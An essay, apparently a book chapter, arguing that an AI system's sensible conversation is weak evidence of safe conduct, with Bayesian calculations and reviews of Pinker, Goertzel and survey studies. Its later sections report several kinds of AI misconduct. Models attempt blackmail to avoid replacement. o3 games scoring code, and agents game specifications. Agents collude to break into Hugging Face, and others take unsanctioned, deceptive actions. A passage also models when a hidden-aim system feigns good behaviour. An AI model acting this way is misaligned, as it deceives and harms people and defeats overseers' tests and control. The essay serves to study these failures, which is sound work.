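In the experiment $d$ was 25. If a player becomes strong enough to earn 47 without its partner's help, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.67. If it can earn 49, no value of $\delta$ is high enough, because it does better alone than it did by cooperating. A system that could replace everyone it depended on would be in this position, unlike a ruler who still needs his guards to protect him.

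People can also cooperate while behaving well only towards those who can withhold something from them. An eighteenth-century slave trader in Liverpool bought his cargoes on credit, so he needed a reputation among other merchants for paying his debts. He did not depend on the people chained in his ship for credit, so his need for it gave him no reason to treat them well. His honesty towards the merchants made him richer and helped him enslave more people.

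One answer to this is that people prefer partners who keep their promises without calculating whether it benefits them. The slave trader's creditors might reasonably have worried about what he would do if he no longer needed them. If they could tell that he kept his promises only while it benefited him, he would have had a reason to become truly honest. The machine had the same reason when it made itself hate breaking promises so that Alice would cooperate.

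There is some evidence that people have this preference. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and her colleagues published experiments in which people could help someone with or without first checking how much it would cost. Those who helped without checking won more trust from other players and turned out to be more trustworthy. But people were less likely to check when others could see whether they had.

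## Judging a system by how reasonable it seems

A chatbot acts mainly by answering people, so someone is nearly always watching it, and it usually makes a good impression. For example, GPT-4o refused Thorstad's plan to give everyone a tumour and explained what was wrong with it. Many people find answers like this reassuring.

1. The system reasons well in conversation.
2. A good reasoner would see that a seriously harmful act is senseless.
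3. A system that sees this will not do it.

If all three premises are true, the system will not do anything seriously harmful. But a good conversation supports only the first. It shows apparent reasonableness, which is the impression of sound judgement created by what a system says and how it explains itself. The other two premises need separate support.

### Pinker's version

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses stories in which an AI pursues a goal and ignores everything else people care about. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

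Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. The AI in them is "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Its designers are clever enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. Pinker says that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could not forget to install these abilities in an otherwise brilliant machine.

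*The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment* describes a common version of the paperclip story, in which John asks his AI, Mary, to get as many paperclips as she can. She takes him literally, empties his bank account, and eventually turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips. The essay says that the thought experiment leaves readers with a common misconception about AI safety. In Bostrom's original story, the AI's final goal is to make paperclips, and nobody misunderstands a request. An AI with that goal could agree that John only wanted a boxful and still keep making more.

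Suppose a couple go away the week before their wedding and tell their house-sitter to help himself to anything in the fridge, where they have left the wedding cake. One house-sitter might eat the cake because he thinks "anything" includes it. Another might know the couple didn't mean the cake, but not care whether they have one. A third might know what they meant and want them to have the cake, but give in to temptation at two in the morning and eat it.

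Pinker's argument rules out only the house-sitter who misunderstands the instructions. A very intelligent system could understand an instruction without sharing its purpose or acting on it.

Pinker makes much the same point earlier in the essay. He tells people who fear that a highly intelligent machine would want to dominate us that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Goals, in his view, are extraneous to intelligence. If so, a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. Perhaps engineers would build the machine to want what its users want, as Pinker could reply, but its intelligence does not guarantee that they would.

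His remark about conflicting goals has a similar problem. A machine can balance only the goals it has. A paperclip maximiser might skilfully balance making paperclips today against building factories to make more later, yet give no weight to the people living where the factories will go.

*Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes Phil Torres's complaint that Pinker attacks straw men, including when he discusses the dangers of a superintelligence with the wrong values. The complaint seems fair about the stories of misunderstanding, although people worried about AI have often told them that way themselves.

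In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker made a different objection. According to Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he thinks people who worry about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning from one dubious assumption after another. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but also a reason to distrust the reassurance that a system that converses sensibly will act safely, which depends on two doubtful assumptions.

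### More recent versions

Goertzel accepts that a system could in theory be extremely intelligent and have stupid values, but in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) he argues that this is unlikely in practice. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel thinks a mind with a deep and broad understanding of the universe would tend towards nuance and would not stubbornly pursue a single goal. He points out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and that humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than other mammals do.

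Comparing animals gives only weak evidence that intelligence makes them more caring. Mammals feed their young, which gives them a reason to be caring that has little to do with intelligence. Octopuses are intelligent, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another. Humans can feel sorry for whales, but they also hunted several whale species almost to extinction.

Goertzel also says that language models show that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, and he finds it hopeful that training can influence how the models behave. He is right that this is hopeful, since developers may be able to use training to give a system good values. But if a system's values depend on its training, we can infer little about them from its intelligence unless we also know how its developers trained it.

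The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on testing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system will have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. A system that lacked common sense or took commands too literally would fail in that earlier work. This supports Pinker's point that engineers would not give a system control of the universe without testing it. How much the argument helps depends on whether other unsafe systems would also fail.

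### What a good impression is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares think conversation is a poor test of whether an AI is friendly. If an AI insists that it is, they write, "that's just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said that sort of thing. In the online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that developers can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those in its training, but that this friendliness may not last once the AI has new technology and new options.

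Bayes' rule shows how much a good impression should change someone's mind. Let $S$ mean that a system's conduct will be safe, $U$ that it will be unsafe, and $R$ that the system seems reasonable in conversation. Then

$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)+P(R\mid U)\,P(U)}.$$

Suppose that before talking to a system, you think there is a probability of 0.80 that it is safe. Suppose also that 98% of safe systems seem reasonable, and so do 90% of unsafe ones. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe, and 784 of those seem reasonable. The other 200 are unsafe, and 180 of those seem reasonable. The probability that a reasonable-seeming system is safe is therefore

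$$\frac{784}{784+180}\approx0.81.$$

The conversation has raised the probability by about one percentage point. If only 30% of unsafe systems could seem reasonable, the same conversation would raise it to 93%.

| Share of unsafe systems that seem reasonable | Probability of safety if the system seems reasonable | Probability of safety if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.10 |

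The value of a good impression as evidence of safety depends on how often an unsafe system would make one too. If an employer gives every applicant the interview questions and model answers in advance, a good interview shows mainly that the applicant has read them. Developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. People prefer answers that sound thoughtful and considerate, so the training rewards such answers whatever else the model has learned.

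An unsafe system can give good advice without deceiving anyone, because its developers may have trained it thoroughly to give such advice but much less thoroughly to follow it during a long task. Some unsafe systems might also try to look better than they are, as Blair suspected the psychopaths he studied of doing.

A bad impression can be far more informative than a good one. With the first set of figures, a system that seems unreasonable has only a 0.44 probability of being safe. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be consistent when they treat a chatbot's harmful outbursts as important evidence and largely discount its friendliness. But they cannot discount the friendliness completely, because if an outburst should make us more worried, the absence of one should make us at least slightly less worried.

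### Tests that would tell more

A better test would be one that safe systems usually pass and unsafe ones usually fail. Asking a system whether it would steal is a poor test, because both kinds can give the right answer. A more informative test would give the system a long bookkeeping job in which it could steal, with no sign that anyone was checking.

To estimate how often unsafe systems pass the test, researchers can also train a model to have a known bad aim and count how often it passes. If it passes nine times out of ten, passing is weak evidence of safety, however sensible the answers look. The estimate would be rough, because models made unsafe on purpose may be easier or harder to catch than models that became unsafe by accident.

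In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. One exercise with one model cannot establish a reliable pass rate, but this result is what we would expect if unsafe systems can easily hold a good conversation.

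### Inferring morality from intelligence

People may also trust an AI without talking to it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers and Jim Everett tested whether people expect an AI to be moral merely because it is intelligent. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total.

In the five main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some studies compared people who read that the agent was highly intelligent with people who read that it had very little intelligence. In others, the agent began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough, which in Tom's case was a pill.

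The word "intelligent" might suggest wisdom or understanding, and so naturally lead people to expect good morals too. In three of the studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were. This is close to Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

They also asked separate questions about moral competence and moral motivation. The competence questions covered how well the agent knew moral norms, foresaw good and bad outcomes and explained its judgements. The motivation questions covered how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

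Participants expected a more intelligent system to have both more moral competence and more moral motivation. The first expectation makes sense, but the definition gave them no reason for the second. In the study that compared separate groups, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16% in ratings of moral motivation, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

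The other two studies used the breakthrough. In one, 362 people rated the agent before and after it. In the other, 365 people said directly how much they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. The table gives each effect size as Cohen's $d$, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Method | Rating | AI | Human |
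|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Before and after | Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Before and after | Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Direct question | Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Direct question | Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Direct question | Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Direct question | Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants' judgments of the AI and the human differed most on trust. They thought greater intelligence would make OmegaAI much more trustworthy, but expected little or no improvement in Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people can more easily imagine deliberate cruelty in a human than in an AI. Most people have also heard of clever swindlers, but they may not picture a machine as one.

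When answering the direct questions, participants who expected moral motivation to rise more also tended to expect trustworthiness to rise more and danger to rise less. Once Myers and Everett controlled for moral motivation, expecting a larger rise in moral competence was associated with slightly less trust. People seem to care most about what an agent wants, which is what they can learn least about from its intelligence.

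The results on danger were mixed, so participants did not simply conclude that an intelligent AI was safe. People who rated OmegaAI before and after the breakthrough rated it very slightly less dangerous afterwards, although the evidence for this was weak. Those who answered the direct question expected it to become more dangerous. In the two studies that compared separate groups, describing the AI as more intelligent had no clear effect on how dangerous people thought it was. Myers and Everett think two beliefs may have opposite effects, since a more intelligent AI could do more harm but might also seem less inclined to.

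People may also be partly justified in attributing more moral motivation to a more intelligent machine. A machine with very low intelligence may not know what harm is, in which case it can hardly care about avoiding it. But two of the pilot studies started with an AI comparable to current models, and people still rated it as more moral after its intelligence increased.

The studies have other limits. Participants read short descriptions (vignettes) of an imaginary AI and an imaginary man, and their answers had no consequences. They had to choose a number even if they had no opinion about whether OmegaAI was fair. People who use a real AI every day might judge it differently. All participants in the main studies were from the UK, so people elsewhere may not make the same inference.

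The inference may often be correct today. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to developers' safety work, not to intelligence itself. If the public credits intelligence, it may see less need for that work, and the inference could stop being accurate.

### Rating a machine's moral advice

People have also rated moral judgements from real models, not just from the imaginary OmegaAI. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations by humans, without knowing at first that a machine had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's as better in almost every respect, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When they were then asked which ones came from a computer, they guessed correctly more often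 than chance, possibly because the computer's were better.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Both models are now old, so these studies are mainly of historical interest. They show that by 2024 a machine could make an excellent impression on moral questions. The advice may well have been good, and someone with a difficult family problem might have been wise to take it. But calling the writer trustworthy is a judgement about character, and a few paragraphs are a poor basis for that. GPT-4o was also the model that Betley's team made harmful with a little fine-tuning.

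### When good conduct is good evidence

Ignoring good conduct altogether would be a mistake. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that Yudkowsky and Soares almost do this. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but this does not make their argument wrong. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

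Barnett and colleagues compare this with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be trying to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should take the possibility of poisoning seriously.

We are right to trust a coworker who brings in cookies, because long experience of offices shows that hardly anyone poisons their colleagues. The cookies themselves don't show that he is trustworthy, since a poisoner would bring them too. We have no comparable experience with machines much more intelligent than humans.

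Barnett and colleagues argue separately that dangerous AI will be rare, because "you do get what you train for." Evolution could shape human behaviour only through genes, they say, whereas training adjusts the whole network that produces an AI's behaviour. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest on loans. The child will very probably come to think so too.

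This is a reason to start with a probability of safety above 0.80. But it is only reassuring if developers reward the right things. The OpenAI model with the reversed reward was also doing what its training rewarded when it wrote obscene text all night.

They also say that developers have made AI much more controllable by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. This has removed many faults, but it removes the noticeable ones first, so after many rounds the faults that remain are more likely to be ones that do not show up in ordinary use.

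The best argument for trusting good conduct is that there has been so much of it. Suppose, as before, that a safe system seems reasonable in 98% of conversations and an unsafe one in 90%, and that each conversation is an independent test. The chance that a system seems reasonable in 20 conversations in a row is then

$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

for a safe system, and

$$0.90^{20}\approx0.12$$

for an unsafe one. A system that manages it has about a 0.96 probability of being safe, up from 0.80.

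But the conversations may not be independent. Perhaps the same 90% of unsafe systems seem reasonable every time, because their faults appear only when they control money or computers. If the same 98% of safe systems also seem reasonable every time, the probability is still 0.81 after a million conversations. In practice, the conversations are probably partly independent, and varied ones are more useful than repetitive ones because they are more likely to reveal a new fault. They are especially good for finding erratic behaviour or patchy knowledge, since a system with these problems usually can't hide them.

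A system that hides a bad aim on purpose is harder to detect, but it has to pay for its disguise. Let $c$ be what it gives up by behaving well, measured by its own aims. Let $G$ be the value of some later opportunity that it will get only if people trust it, and let $\Delta p$ be how much behaving well now raises its chance of getting that opportunity. It will behave well as long as

$$c<\Delta p\,G.$$

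In an ordinary conversation, $c$ is close to zero. A paperclip maximiser loses almost no paperclips by giving kind advice about a divorce, so its kindness is very weak evidence. Passing up the chance to take over a small wire factory is stronger evidence, because the factory would have made a lot of paperclips. But if the later opportunity is worth 1,000 factories and good behaviour raises the maximiser's chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the maximiser will give up anything worth less than 100 factories to behave well.

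The test is much harder to fake if the system believes nobody will ever find out what it did. Then $\Delta p$ is zero, and a system with a bad aim has no reason to give up even one factory. Good behaviour here is strong evidence against a bad aim, provided the system was able to take the factory and had not guessed it was being tested.

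## What AI systems do when their stated judgement is sound

Researchers have put AI models in situations where the model can get a better result by breaking the rules and has little reason to think anyone will notice. Many of these models can correctly say what the rules are and why they matter, so the researchers can compare what a model says is right with what it does.

When a system's actions differ from its stated judgement, the cause may be a bad aim, such as wanting a high score by any means, or poor judgement about the situation. Or the people who set the task may have asked for something impossible or rewarded the wrong thing. One case can involve all of these, as when a pushy salesman with an unreachable quota and a poor grasp of the law sells a pensioner a loan she can't repay.

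### Blackmail in an imaginary company

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how AI agents behave under pressure. An agent is an AI model that acts by itself over many steps, for example by reading and sending emails. The study grew out of an earlier test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic describes in a passage quoted in Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. The model saw emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair.

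Lynch and colleagues extended the test to 16 models from several developers. They gave each model a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industry, and control of a fictional company's email. They then gave it a reason to misbehave, which was either an executive's plan to replace it or a new company strategy that conflicted with its goal. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep operating. In the main blackmail scenario, five of the models behaved as follows.

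| Model | Share of runs with a blackmail attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Other models attempted blackmail much less often. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in about 1% of runs, in a version of the story that the researchers adapted because the model had misread the original.

Some models wrote down the moral objection before they acted. Grok 3 Beta described blackmail as risky and unethical in its reasoning, then concluded that the threat of shutdown made it the most effective option. A model told not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96% without those instructions.

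Nobody had trained these models on harmful examples, as Betley's team did to produce emergent misalignment, or given them a cruel goal. Promoting American industry is an ordinary aim. The models seem to have given morality some weight, since some of them hesitated, but not enough to outweigh the goal or the threat. Plato's view of moral knowledge rules out this failure, while internalism allows it.

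The obvious criticism is that the story is contrived. The emails present the affair, the replacement and the deadline together, and leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A model that has learned from thrillers might choose blackmail simply because a reader would expect it from the plot. Lynch and colleagues admit that their scenarios may have this effect, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compared research of this kind with the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes language. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

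One result counts against the idea that the models were only playing along. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it was in a test. A model that treated every run as fiction should not show that difference. But the model's remarks may not reflect what drove its choice, and the 55% rate comes from a story designed to tempt it, so it is almost no evidence of how often an email assistant would blackmail a real employer.

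Newer models no longer take the harmful action in the blackmail scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated that scenario and another in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor, to test whether a new way of prompting models to reason about ethics would reduce harmful actions. The rate of harmful actions was 0% in all 16 combinations tested, which left nothing to reduce. The models clearly refused to leak the files, but in the blackmail scenario they often hedged or reached the length limit in the middle of what looked like a refusal.

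The zero is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Developers may have made their models more scrupulous in general, or the models may have learned to recognise a scenario that newspapers and researchers had discussed for a year. A test that every model passes can't show which explanation is right. As the researchers say, a real test would now need harder, less public scenarios.

### Cheating that the model disowns

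Programming tests are less dramatic and closer to what AI agents do every day. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

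How often o3 cheated depended greatly on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks, though it may have missed some. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could read the scoring code. On one task in that set, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Its understanding was imperfect, since on some other tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Still, o3 could often identify exactly what was wrong with its behaviour, whereas earlier programs that cheated at games had no representation of what their designers intended.

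By the Bayes calculation in the previous section, o3's answers on that task carried no information about its conduct, because a model that was going to do the work honestly could not have given a better answer than o3 did after cheating.

METR also tried changing the instructions, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR cautions that this story was contrived and that the model may not have believed it.

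A participant in a one-week programme run by BlueDot Impact later reproduced part of the result. In that set-up, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not reduce the cheating. Adding one line that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced it to three runs in ten. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because the clearer instructions gave the model no new information, while the threat changed what it could expect to gain.

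METR left the scoring code where o3 could read it, but poor task design doesn't fully explain why o3 repeatedly exploited this loophole. METR also gave its tasks to people, who could earn money for high scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. People did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR's explanation is that developers reward models for high scores on tasks much like these, but train them to respect people's intentions mostly in settings that look more like conversation. A model could therefore learn to discuss cheating correctly in conversation and still cheat on tasks, without lying in either setting. METR acknowledges that o3 may also have treated some tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions were fair.

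Punishing detected cheating may not solve the problem. OpenAI has found that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in cleverer ways that a monitor is less likely to spot. In 2025 the cheating was easy to notice because the models described it openly. METR warned that if these obvious cases disappeared, testers would have to check more carefully whether the cheating had stopped.

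### More reasoning and more cheating

A year later, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether models also cheat outside programming. They built eight situations in which the model could score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. Five of them involved no code.

| Situation | What counted as cheating |
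|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose instructions are missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a better email assistant |
| Sales | Meeting a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming | Writing code that passes every test, including one with a wrong answer |

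Some of these acts might be innocent on their own. For example, a customer service agent might forget the link. The researchers therefore compared pairs of cases. If the agent leaves the link out of 30% of conversations with angry customers and 10% of conversations with friendly ones, its cheating rate is the difference, 20%.

Every model tested cheated at least some of the time in most situations. Grok 4 cheated most, and two Claude models cheated least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It looked at the checking program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

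Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems, often in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after this training. The cheating rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. A 170% rise would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, cheating rose by 43% in situations without code and by 301% in those with it.

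Part of the rise may come from greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder situations to cheat. That would still be bad news, since a lack of skill would have been hiding the tendency. Giving a model more room to reason also made cheating slightly more common in all six models compared, but for three of them the difference could be due to chance, and the effect varied between situations.

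These results are hard to reconcile with the view that better reasoners behave better. Training made the models better at solving problems, and they also used this skill to game the scoring. Some of the situations were unfair, such as that of the sales agent, which could not meet its quota honestly. But an honest salesman in that position would report that he had missed his quota. Allowing models to give up, or explicitly telling them not to use the loophole, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

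The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026. The differences between developers suggest that capability does not inevitably lead to cheating. Something Anthropic did differently from xAI, the maker of Grok, seems to have reduced cheating.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had passed its tests without cheating, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

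About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has not said how many of them received harmful advice or followed it. If one in 10,000 had acted on a bad suggestion, that would have been 50,000 people in a week. The fault reached people all over the world in the same few days, far more than one flattering friend could advise.

OpenAI attributes this to paying too much attention to short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up. Its tests before the release looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

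GPT-4o had poor judgement about when to agree with people because OpenAI had rewarded agreement in training. There is no sign that it had a plan or wanted anything from its users. The same model line had given the moral advice that Americans rated slightly above a professional ethicist's. Its ability to give good advice evidently did not stop it from encouraging someone to do something rash.

The case also shows how a defective system can gain influence without force or fraud. Users' approval normally works as a check, because people stop using a bad product, but here it helped cause the problem. The update lost its influence only because some people complained loudly and OpenAI could restore the old version.

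### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many of the AI agents in an OpenAI exercise went beyond it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations. The exercise measured how well the agents could break into computer programs, and was supposed to keep each of them isolated. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, to investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

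About 1,200 agents made contact with one another without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents in contact with the group joined in. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. Most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running with some of its safety filters switched off.

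The agents appeared to be trying to pass their test. The designers of the exercise estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be completed as instructed. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and they treated Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the scoring program. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in that program. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 seemed to be looking mainly for solutions or records of other attempts.

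The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify any agent that had reached the answer improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer like that. Agents that had the answers could have submitted them and received full marks. This false belief led hundreds of agents to put days of skilled work into attacking a company that had nothing to do with their problem.

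The agents judged right and wrong better than they judged the scorer. The investigators found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third decided against a step that could have shut down parts of Hugging Face's systems, but carried on with the rest of the attack. When one agent proposed emailing a stranger to get access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

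Moral concerns like these rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted anyone. One reasoned that reporting the problem was not its task.

The badly designed test clearly contributed, since most of the trouble began with agents that could not pass it honestly. But a human contractor with an impossible assignment would normally complain to the client, not break into another company. The investigators found nothing to suggest that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The agents behaved as if other people's property mattered a little, but much less than passing the test.

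The agents were public-spirited toward one another. Many shared discoveries that could no longer benefit them, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. They may have done this because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Their cooperation made the group more capable, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was not part of the group.

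Like the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect from AI, the attack was unintended, and it grew out of a faulty test. But hundreds of agents worked toward the same end for days, whereas in a system with high error-incoherence their actions would have scattered at random.

Some of the details may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

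### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

Later the same month, AISI had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber security test with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the open internet that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

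| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares overstate how regular the behaviour was. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and the runs were not independent because some later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

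Several of the actions involved deceiving people. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because the person an agent was trying to fool looked at its work and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI acknowledges that it contributed to the behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI had also not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But the faulty instructions explain only some of the behaviour, since some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

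AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. An agent may have deceived someone because it took them for a character in a simulation, which is a serious mistake of fact, or it may have known the person was real and been willing to deceive them anyway. The victim would notice no difference, but a developer who wants to prevent the next incident needs to know which happened.

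### Larger models and human moral opinion

However, as models have grown, their moral judgements have on average moved closer to people's. Some of the best evidence draws on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Their choices show how strongly people prefer, for example, to save the young over the old or many people over a few.

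bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put dilemmas of this kind to 52 models. The proprietary models and the open models with more than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, came relatively close to human judgements. Among open models, larger ones were closer.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trend with a formula. Let $h_i$ be the strength of people's preference on the $i$th question, such as young against old, and $m_i$ the strength of the model's. The distance between them is

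$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-h_i)^2},$$

and it shrinks as a power of the model's size $N$,

$$D\propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a model ten times as large would be about a fifth closer to human opinion. The pattern held across models from different developers, which makes it less likely that one company's methods produced it. The researchers could not check whether the models' training data included Moral Machine scenarios, because most developers don't disclose that data.

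Myers and Everett's explanation, developers' safety work, is plausible for many kinds of moral question, and the differences in cheating between Claude and Grok suggest that developers' choices matter. The Moral Machine results fit this explanation less well. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that newer versions of a model did not consistently agree with people more than older versions did, although developers had presumably done more safety work on them. Model size seems to matter apart from safety work, perhaps because larger models learn more from human writing, including people's views on whom to save. But developers may also take more care over their largest models, so the effect of size alone is uncertain.

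In either case, the measure covers only models' answers. These are evidence of moral competence, and o3 showed plenty of it when it answered "no" ten times. Agreeing with average opinion also does not make a model right. Most of the people in the Moral Machine data were from Western countries, and on average they preferred to save people of high social status, so a model could move closer to human opinion by giving less weight to the lives of homeless people.

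Tests of conduct provide better evidence for the defence, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the company had assessed an earlier and more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and that it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This assessment covers behaviour as well as opinions. Anthropic's models also cheated least in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

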